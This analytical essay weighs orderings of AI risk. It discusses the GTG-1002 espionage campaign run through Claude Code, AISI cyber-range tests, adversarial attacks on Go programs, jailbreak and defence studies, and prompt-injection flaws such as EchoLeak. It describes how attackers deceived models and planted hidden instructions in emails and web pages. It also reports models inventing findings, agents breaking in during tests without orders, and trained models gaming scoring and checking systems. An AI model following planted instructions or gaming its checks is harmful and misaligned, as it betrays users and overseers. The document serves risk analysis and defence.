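The biology evidence weakly supports the second ordering, in which accidents come first because weak systems give malicious people little help. Wrong advice held back novices in 2025, and newer models seem to make fewer of those mistakes. But none of these studies measured how much harm accidents caused over the same period. The first ordering could still be right if dominance means expected harm or the chance of catastrophe.

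## The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025 and the spread of cyber capability

Hackers have already used AI to break into real organisations. The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. By contrast, nobody has confirmed a biological attack in which AI materially helped.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days tracing it and banning accounts. It confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

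Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of the attacks. People chose the targets and approved each escalation:

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named each target |
| Finding a way in | 1 to 4 hours of searching for flaws and preparing an attack | 2 to 10 minutes to review the findings and approve the attack |
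| Moving through the network | Collected login details and tested where they worked | Approved the use of stolen logins and access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | 2 to 6 hours of extracting and sorting | 5 to 20 minutes to approve what to take |

In the two stages for which times are available, the human operators accounted for between 1% and 14% of the total time. Those few minutes still mattered, because they were when a person could have called off the attack.

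The operators deceived the model about their purpose, so under the sorting rule the case is adversarial as well as malicious.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, supplying login details that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But this kind of error is easy to catch, since trying a password shows whether it works. That probably helps explain why a model that was only partly capable was already useful to hackers in 2025.

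### How good the evidence is

Nearly everything public about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Its account names no victims and includes no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check how many break-ins there were or how serious they were.

The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the volume, pattern and speed of requests, which peaked at several operations a second. That is too fast for a person typing, but ordinary software can work just as fast. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, many of which ran automatically long before language models existed.

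Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model was analysing stolen material and not just writing explanations for its operators. This is reasonable evidence that Claude did real work, but it doesn't measure how much Claude added to the attackers' capability. A state-backed team might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly or with more people.

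The attribution is less certain than Anthropic's wording suggests. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking groups and their methods, describes the attackers as having a "likely China nexus". Its entry otherwise closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent confirmation.

Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate the attack and to play it down. It recommends AI for cyber defence and sells a model that can do it, so a dramatic attack helps its case. It also had to admit that spies had used its product in a real operation. The campaign probably happened roughly as described, but the exact share of the work the model did is much less certain.

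### What models can do without help

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) make Anthropic's account more plausible and show how much the models have improved since.

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. A newer version of the same model did twice as well in the tests described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

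AI had solved AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, by December. It was better protected than The Last Ones and, unlike that network, had no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
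| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one run cut short by a technical fault |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

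These networks were easier to attack than many real ones. Neither had a security team trying to stop the intruder, and The Last Ones did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. On Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' safeguards. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also let them start further inside the network than intended, though they still had no login details.

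The lack of a security team may matter most. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly any better at evading detection, scoring 52% on the evasion tasks against the older model's 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

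Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) interprets the December result in much the same way. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He does not think the test proves they could reliably defeat a hardened organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

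AISI also measures progress by the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months it had estimated three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that AISI's tasks were too short to measure them properly. Each of the six longest tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

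### Malicious use since the campaign

The incident record showed that attackers used AI more in 2026 and delegated more of the work to it. In September, Anthropic published another threat report, *Countering misuse of AI*. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research run by a German institute, lists 37 of Anthropic's numbered threat groups under that report. We can infer little about damage from this count, and some of the groups may not be hackers.

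The effects have reached public services. Engadget reported in December that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had been down for days after an "AI-powered hack". Engadget did not explain what the AI had done, which could be anything from writing a good email to running a campaign like GTG-1002. The FBI has started an effort called Countershift to combat AI cyberattacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

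Malicious use is growing, and in the GTG-1002 case it was serious. But spying and a few days of lost service are far less severe than the large-scale destruction in the 2023 Senate forecast. If the strongest models can do what AISI found, one would expect worse attacks, unless attackers mostly can't get access to those models.

### Restricted models and the open-weight lag

GTG-1002 used a commercial product, but since April 2026 developers have kept some of their strongest cyber models from the general public. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that Anthropic suggested Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In May, OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5-Cyber,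 but only to vetted security professionals, according to infosecge's *The AI cyber race* (2026). For Astra, OpenAI added stricter limits on accounts that it considers higher risk.

These restrictions suggest a different order of risks, with malicious use peaking late. Developers would have the first accidents with each new generation of models, and most criminals would have to wait until an open-weight model matched its capabilities.

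How long they wait depends on what is measured:

- Overall capability: Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated about eight months for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the same month.
- Cyber capability: AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives 4 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

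The range for cyber is wide partly because the lag depends on the task. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. On short, separate tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has only a few such networks.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the leader can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a model 4 months behind can (2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8), and about 2.8 times as long as one 7 months behind. The difference was even larger in a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, another open-weight model from China. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study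 shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a given flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

If the cyber lag also held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. With the same lag, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI warns that the older lags do not predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat jumps as large as Mythos Preview's. Haigh uses a lag of 4 to 6 months and thinks open-weight models will probably reach Astra's level of cyber skill at some point in 2027.

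Developers of open-weight models can also choose to keep their models' hacking ability behind the frontier. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, against 90.5% for a similar version without such measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has independently verified these figures. If they are right, the measures doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

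### What the lag means for the order

At each level of capability, the lag puts months between accidents and malicious use. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for two months before a restricted release, and an open-weight model matches it six months after that release. During those eight months, almost anything that goes wrong at that level of capability will involve the company, its chosen partners or someone who has got past the restrictions. The 2026 break-ins, which agents carried out during testing without anyone ordering them to, happened during such a period.

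A delay of 4 to 7 months doesn't make malicious use late in general, because criminals can use an older model if it is good enough, and many organisations are easy targets. The delay matters only for attacks that older models can't carry out. For those attacks, it would be a small part of a phase that lasts many years, but it could be a large part if AI goes from useful assistant to highly autonomous agent in a year or two, as Amodei now thinks possible.

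The lag could also be shortest for the groups able to do the most damage. A state might steal a model, or it might deceive one it can access, as GTG-1002 did.

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, and AISI met almost no resistance from safeguards when it tested recent ones. Price will also deter few people. At advertised rates, a long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the four on that test. Each level of capability therefore stays available to criminals indefinitely, and malicious use could keep growing for years after the first accidents. Whether it does depends largely on how well defenders use the time before the capability spreads.

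### Whether AI will favour the defenders

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that cybersecurity is "probably defense-dominated", meaning that AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, he starts from the reasons why software is insecure now:

- Companies earn money from new features and often don't pay for the damage their bugs cause, so they underinvest in fixing them.
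- Small organisations, such as hospitals and city halls, can't afford staff to install updates and watch their networks around the clock.
- People fall for tricks, such as a web address with one letter changed.

AI could help with all three. If writing code becomes almost free, companies no longer have to choose between features and fixes. In the longer run, AI might help prove mathematically that important software does what it should. A small charity could have an AI system watching for attacks all night. AI systems fall for tricks too, but different ones from people, so the two together might be harder to fool than either alone.

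Barak cautions, however, that attackers may adopt AI sooner, so they could have the advantage in the short run, and that small organisations will need help to get the benefits. His more general argument about attack and defence also depends on well-meaning people having much more computing power than malicious ones and using it wisely. He concludes that governments and companies should put at least as much effort into spreading defensive tools as into blocking attackers.

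Eric Rescorla is less optimistic than Barak about the near future. In a draft from the same month, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) writes that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Attackers have similar tools to defenders, so they are likely to find the same flaws and use them before defenders can install a fix. Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which seems to be a success for defence, but Rescorla points out that Mozilla had early access to the model.

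He is also unsure about using AI to rewrite old software in safer programming languages. Developers used AI to move Bun, a widely used tool, to a new language in less than two weeks. But people can't easily review that much new code, so they have to trust the AI that wrote it.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Barak concedes that the short run may be bad, and Rescorla accepts that defenders may eventually remove most of the flaws. The ranking of the risks depends on whether defenders remove those flaws before open-weight models can find them.

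An invented example shows how this works. A restricted model finds a serious flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use, and the maker releases a fix the same day. An open-weight model able to find the flaw arrives some months later. The table shows how many hospitals are still exposed when it does:

| Time for half of the remaining hospitals to install the fix | Exposed after 4 months | Exposed after 7 months |
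|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 63 | 8 |
| 3 months | 397 | 198 |
| 6 months | 630 | 445 |

Three extra months of lag help, but installing fixes faster usually helps more. If half the remaining hospitals install the fix every month, only 63 are still exposed after the shorter lag, compared with 445 after the longer lag if half install it every six months. The example favors defenders because it assumes that a fix exists and that attackers can't work out the flaw from it.

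Haigh wants organisations to install fixes within hours rather than days, and he admits that none of his advice is new. Many organisations, including underfunded hospitals, have known what to do for years and haven't done it. This supports Barak's view if AI can take over the tedious work, but weakens it if those hospitals are the last to get the AI.

Barak's condition about computing power also seems less reassuring now. An attack on Zero Energy cost $168, so an attacker doesn't need much computing power to try hundreds of targets. A company could in principle spend the same $168 to find its own weak points first, but it would need access to a model that will do the work, and developers now restrict those models. Vetted access programmes help only if they reach beyond large technology companies.

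Barak is probably right about well-run organisations in the long term. Rescorla's view seems more likely to be right for badly maintained systems over the next year or two, especially if open-weight models reach Astra's level in 2027. Malicious use of AI for hacking would then rise for a while before better defences reduced it.

GTG-1002 moderately supports the first ordering, in which malicious use comes before loss of control, because a capable group caused serious intended harm with a model that still invented results and needed a person's approval at each escalation. Restricted release since April 2026 weakly supports the second ordering for the newest capabilities, because accidents can happen at developers a few months before most criminals get comparable models.

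## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The spies behind GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude before it would help them. When a trick works on a language model, it is hard to tell whether opponents will always find tricks or whether the model isn't good enough yet. Programs that play the board game Go are a better test, because they are far stronger than any human player and still lose to opponents that an amateur can beat.

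### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search that looks ahead through possible continuations.

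The researchers could ask KataGo's network what it would do in any position, but they did not use the network's internal numbers. They trained their own program like this:

1. It started from random play. This made it more likely to find strange weaknesses in KataGo than to become a slightly better Go player.
2. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent thinks as it does.
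4. It faced an early, weak version of KataGo first, then stronger versions, and finally versions that searched more before each move.

The first attacking program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

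They repeated the training against the corrected KataGo and got a second attacker, which used about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat KataGo without the correction:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

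The second attacker gets KataGo, which beats professionals, to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Human amateurs don't make this mistake, and they beat the attacker easily.

People can copy the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo and four other strong programs. The human copies worked better than the original attacker, which won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two programs it had not trained on.

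### Why an opponent differs from bad luck

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo played superbly in the positions it normally met, but its worst-case performance was terrible, and ordinary play almost never revealed this.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. If it handles 10,000 ordinary inputs a day, it fails about once every 100 days. An opponent who tries a million random variants has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure:

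1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

The opponent can then reuse the same input. Using it 10,000 times causes as many failures as a million days, or about 2,700 years, of ordinary use.

If the developer makes the model ten times as reliable, ordinary users see a failure every 1,000 days, and the opponent's chance of success with a million tries drops to about 10%. But an opponent who can make 10 million tries is back at 63%, and a failure, once found, is as easy to repeat as before.

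Real opponents usually do better than random guessing because they can learn from each attempt. But developers may notice many odd inputs and close the account, or fix the failure once somebody starts to exploit it. Developers lose these advantages if the opponent can search for failures on a private copy of the model, as Wang and colleagues did.

### How far the defences held

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the dangerous ring. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version, even though that version examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 positions a move, still by capturing rings.

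Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- Practice positions: KataGo's developers kept adding positions from known attacks to its training.
- Repeated attack and defence: the researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, trained a new attacker, and so on for nine rounds.
- A different kind of network: some people suspected that KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patches, was to blame. The researchers trained a strong Go program with another design, a vision transformer.

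All three defended programs lost many games to newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games a new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table won by capturing rings of stones. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

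The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the program's training compute won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Defending against a fixed attack also takes less computing power than finding a new one. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to beat them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think it may be possible to protect a Go program fully by training it against enough different attacks. Their results date from 2024, and later programs may do better.

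Go should be one of the easier settings for building a robust system. The programs play far better than people, each side has a limited set of legal moves, and the goal is simply to beat an opponent. If strong systems fail here, they would probably fail more often in open-ended settings. The best objection is that Go programs may be unusually fragile. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore positions that both copies misjudge. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they may not share this weakness.

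### A wrong aim needs no opponent

KataGo played to win throughout, but an opponent led it into a position that it misjudged. This failure differs from "goal misgeneralisation", in which a model learns the wrong aim in training and competently pursues it in a new situation.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot learns to load parcels into a van that always stands at the north door during training. The robot may have learned to take parcels to the van or to the north door, and nobody can tell which, because both produce the same behaviour. If the van later parks at the south door, a robot that had learned to take parcels to the north door will stack them outside it, even though the robot is as skilled as before and nobody has tricked it.

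Under the sorting rule, this is an accident without an adversarial element. It is also a small version of the misalignment that worries Shah and colleagues most, where a system keeps pursuing a wrong goal in new situations. Failures like this can happen whenever the world changes.

Opponents can exploit these flaws, though. A thief who works out what the robot has learned only has to park at the north door. The flaw is the same in both cases, but the thief can choose the day, come back the next night, and tell others about it.

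### Why robustness may keep lagging behind

Gleave's organisation, the research non-profit FAR.AI, used the Go results to make an argument about AI systems in general. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) says safety researchers have often assumed that systems will become robust as they become more capable, and gives several reasons to doubt this.

Researchers described inputs that fool image classifiers in 2013, and a decade of intense work on defences had not fixed the problem. FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Robustness also seems to reduce accuracy. The best certified defence for images in 2022 classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, which undefended models had managed four years earlier. A company that wants the most capable model has a reason not to accept that loss. Better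 AI also helps attackers, so attack and defence may improve together without changing the balance between them.

FAR.AI counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which is a lenient standard. It gave a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. These are subjective guesses from early 2023.

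The argument is most worrying for AI systems that train or check other AI systems. Developers often train a language model using a second model that has learned to score answers as people would. Training pushes the first model towards whatever scores well, including answers that the second model scores too highly. This already happens on a small scale. Scoring models sometimes give high marks to gibberish, so developers have to keep the main model close to its earlier behaviour. The training process finds the scoring model's mistakes much as Wang's attacker found KataGo's, although nobody intends to fool the scoring model.

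A checking system that developers use only once, at the end of training, is safer because the main model gets no reward for fooling it. But FAR.AI doubts that a company will throw away an extremely expensive model after one failed check. The company will probably adjust the training and try again. If a flawed model has, for illustration, a 5% chance of passing each check, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 64%. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a failure here just as they do when an opponent has a million tries, even though everyone involved wants the model to be safe.

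There are good objections to the pessimistic view, some of which FAR.AI raises itself. Greater capability often improves robustness. KataGo struggles with positions that need careful counting, so its losses may show that it is less intelligent than it looks, and truly intelligent systems may have fewer such gaps. Cryptography is also a hopeful precedent, because people broke every serious cipher for decades, but the encryption standard that the US adopted in 2001 still seems secure in practice.

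I find the claim about training more convincing than the estimated 35% chance that the problem is never solved. Developers already have to work around what the claim describes, while the estimate is a forecast about research that nobody has done yet.

### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) questions whether misuse and misalignment are separate problems. He says that once AI systems are agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself, and that the harm will then unfold much as it would if the system had decided on it alone.

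He also thinks the technical work overlaps. A misaligned model might behave well until some situation makes it switch to a different plan, and a malicious person might plant a "backdoor" in training, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave later. In both cases, researchers have to find the inputs that radically change the model's behaviour before they do damage. Ngo similarly compares jailbreaks to messages that one AI system might send to set off bad behaviour in another. The main difference is that a jailbreak usually comes from a person.

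The warehouse robot example supports his view, because a test that revealed what the robot had actually learned would protect the owner from both the moved van and the thief.

But a shared technical core doesn't make the risks equally large. If a dangerous input is one in a million, the risk depends heavily on whether somebody is looking for it. The remedies also differ, since a company can ban a customer who attacks its model, but bans don't help when the cause is a change in the weather. Ngo's point is a good reason to study the two problems together, but a weaker reason to ignore where the dangerous input comes from.

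### Do bigger models and longer reasoning help?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models become robust simply by growing, which would make adversarial risk fade over time. It covered models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), mostly on sorting text into categories. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. When models had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, attacks nearly always worked on the smallest model but less than 20% of the time on one about 1,500 times as large. In spotting spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another a fiftieth of its size.

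Training on examples of attacks helped models of every size. On several tasks it cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. Attackers still had the advantage, because their success rate rose when both sides doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

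More recently, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. Going from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion multiplied that amount by 20 for a kind of attack that uses a lot of computation, but by only 2.8 for a kind that uses little. Attackers will naturally choose the second kind, which still worked on 94% of harmful requests to the larger model within ten tries.

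Later training did not always help either. In one family of models, the attack that needs little compute succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage of training in how to respond to people, and 90% after the last. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Longer reasoning looks more promising. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI models think for longer before answering. In many cases the attackers' success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. Search helped KataGo in a similar way, cutting the attacker's win rate from 100% to 72%, but it never came close to removing the weakness.

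Two other papers from 2025 suggest that extra reasoning has limits as a defense. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* found that it adds most to models that are already robust, so it may help the most vulnerable models least. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* found that extra reasoning helps, or at least does no harm, if attackers see only the final answer, but makes models easier to attack if the reasoning is exposed.

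### Published defences and the hours they buy

Defences for language models have failed much as KataGo's patches did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks got through. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences, a fixed set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

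A criminal would face different odds from these rates, because Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power and attacked each defence by itself, whereas companies can combine several. They criticise how people test defences. A defence that stops last year's attacks has passed the same kind of test that KataGo passed in May 2023, but an attacker needs only one route that nobody has defended. *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle in earlier research, where each defence answered specific attacks and new attacks then got around it.

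The best public measure of the safeguards on leading commercial models is how long experts take to get past them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute says it found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But jailbreaks are taking longer to find for some models and some kinds of request. For biological misuse, finding one took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier.

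Davies, who works at the institute, reports an increase of this size in *State of Jailbreaks*, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also reports a large difference between subjects, with about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. In Davies' figures, differences in general capability account for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributes the improvement in resistance to companies' engineering work on safeguards. That is encouraging, because companies can choose to do more of this work. It also means that a company that neglects safeguards will get little protection from having a smarter model.

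The results looked similar in 2026. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check how well the final version worked.

Six or seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a curious teenager but a small one for a state. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, seven hours cost $1,400, and the buyer can use the result until the developer notices. Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how hard an attack is. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If other attackers develop something similar, their computing budget and how quickly developers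 detect them will limit what they can do.

### Phase or multiplier

Unlike malicious use and accidents, adversarial risk can't have a phase of its own. The sorting rule classifies harms by whether a person intended them, so every adversarial event is also either malicious use or an accident. An opponent changes how many of those events happen and how bad they are, so adversarial risk acts as a multiplier on the other two.

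The size of the multiplier depends on how much people rely on the model behaving well. Suppose 1,000 people want a model's help with a serious crime, and a jailbreak spreads that leaves the safeguards stopping only half of them (all the numbers are invented):

| Share the safeguards stopped before | People who got help before | People who get help after | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 500 | 50 |
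| 80% | 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| None (open-weight model without safeguards) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

A jailbreak does the most damage where the safeguards had been working best. So as companies release more dangerous models and rely more on safeguards, the multiplier will probably grow, even if each jailbreak takes longer to find.

The multiplier's effect may also change over time. At present it mostly increases malicious use, through jailbreaks. If FAR.AI is right about systems that train and check other systems, the multiplier will later increase loss of control as well, because a capable model could get past the systems meant to catch it. There is much less evidence for this second effect.

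The Go programs and the jailbreak tests strongly support the fourth ordering, in which adversarial risk matters throughout. Attackers have beaten weak models, the strongest commercial models and superhuman Go programs, and most fixes have led to new attacks. The main evidence against this ordering is that some attacks now require more resources. These findings don't favour any of the other three orderings, because the studies measure how often attacks succeed, not how much harm they do.

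## Hidden instructions that turn AI agents against their users

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection someone else hides the instructions and the user is a victim.

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise a recipe page. The page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to answer like a pirate, and her summary comes back in pirate talk. Neither she nor the developer wanted that. A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, so it has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only material to read, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

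Pirate talk is harmless, but the same mistake could hurt her if the assistant can also read her email and send messages. Anthropic points out that one page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose victims.

Under the sorting rule, an incident counts as malicious use if anyone meant harm, even if the user and the developer did not. If a thief hides instructions that make agents send him money, the theft is both malicious use and adversarial. If a prankster's joke garbles somebody's medical notes, the harm is both an accident and adversarial. A hotel owner who hides text to get his hotel recommended over better ones wants bookings rather than harm, so that also counts as an accident, although guests steered to his hotel may say he meant to harm them.

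Incident counts can classify the same event differently. If hidden instructions make an AI assistant send its user's money to a thief, a database sorted by intent would list the event as malicious use, while a register of software flaws would list it as a security failure. The user may know only that the assistant made a strange payment, and report a malfunction. The study by Allmendinger and colleagues counted attacks on AI systems as system failures, so some of the "accidents" in the incident record may have been attacks.

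### EchoLeak, from discovery to repair

In January 2025, Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the flaw as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

An attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions inside, collect other data it had access to, and put the data into a web request that the attacker could see.

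Aim Security told Microsoft promptly, but the fix took nearly five months, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft first tried to block the routes the attack used, but that didn't work. It had a fix ready by April, then found more flaws in May. Microsoft made the final fix on its side, so customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Both classified it as an information-disclosure vulnerability, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak doesn't add to a count of harms, but it does show that a widely sold product had a serious weakness.

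*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw of this kind in Copilot, from February 2024. That attack also began with an email, but the victim had to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security found a version that needed no click. Researchers then found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's research agent, and OpenAI fixed it in August 2025. A ShadowLeak attack would have sent the stolen data from OpenAI's computers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network.

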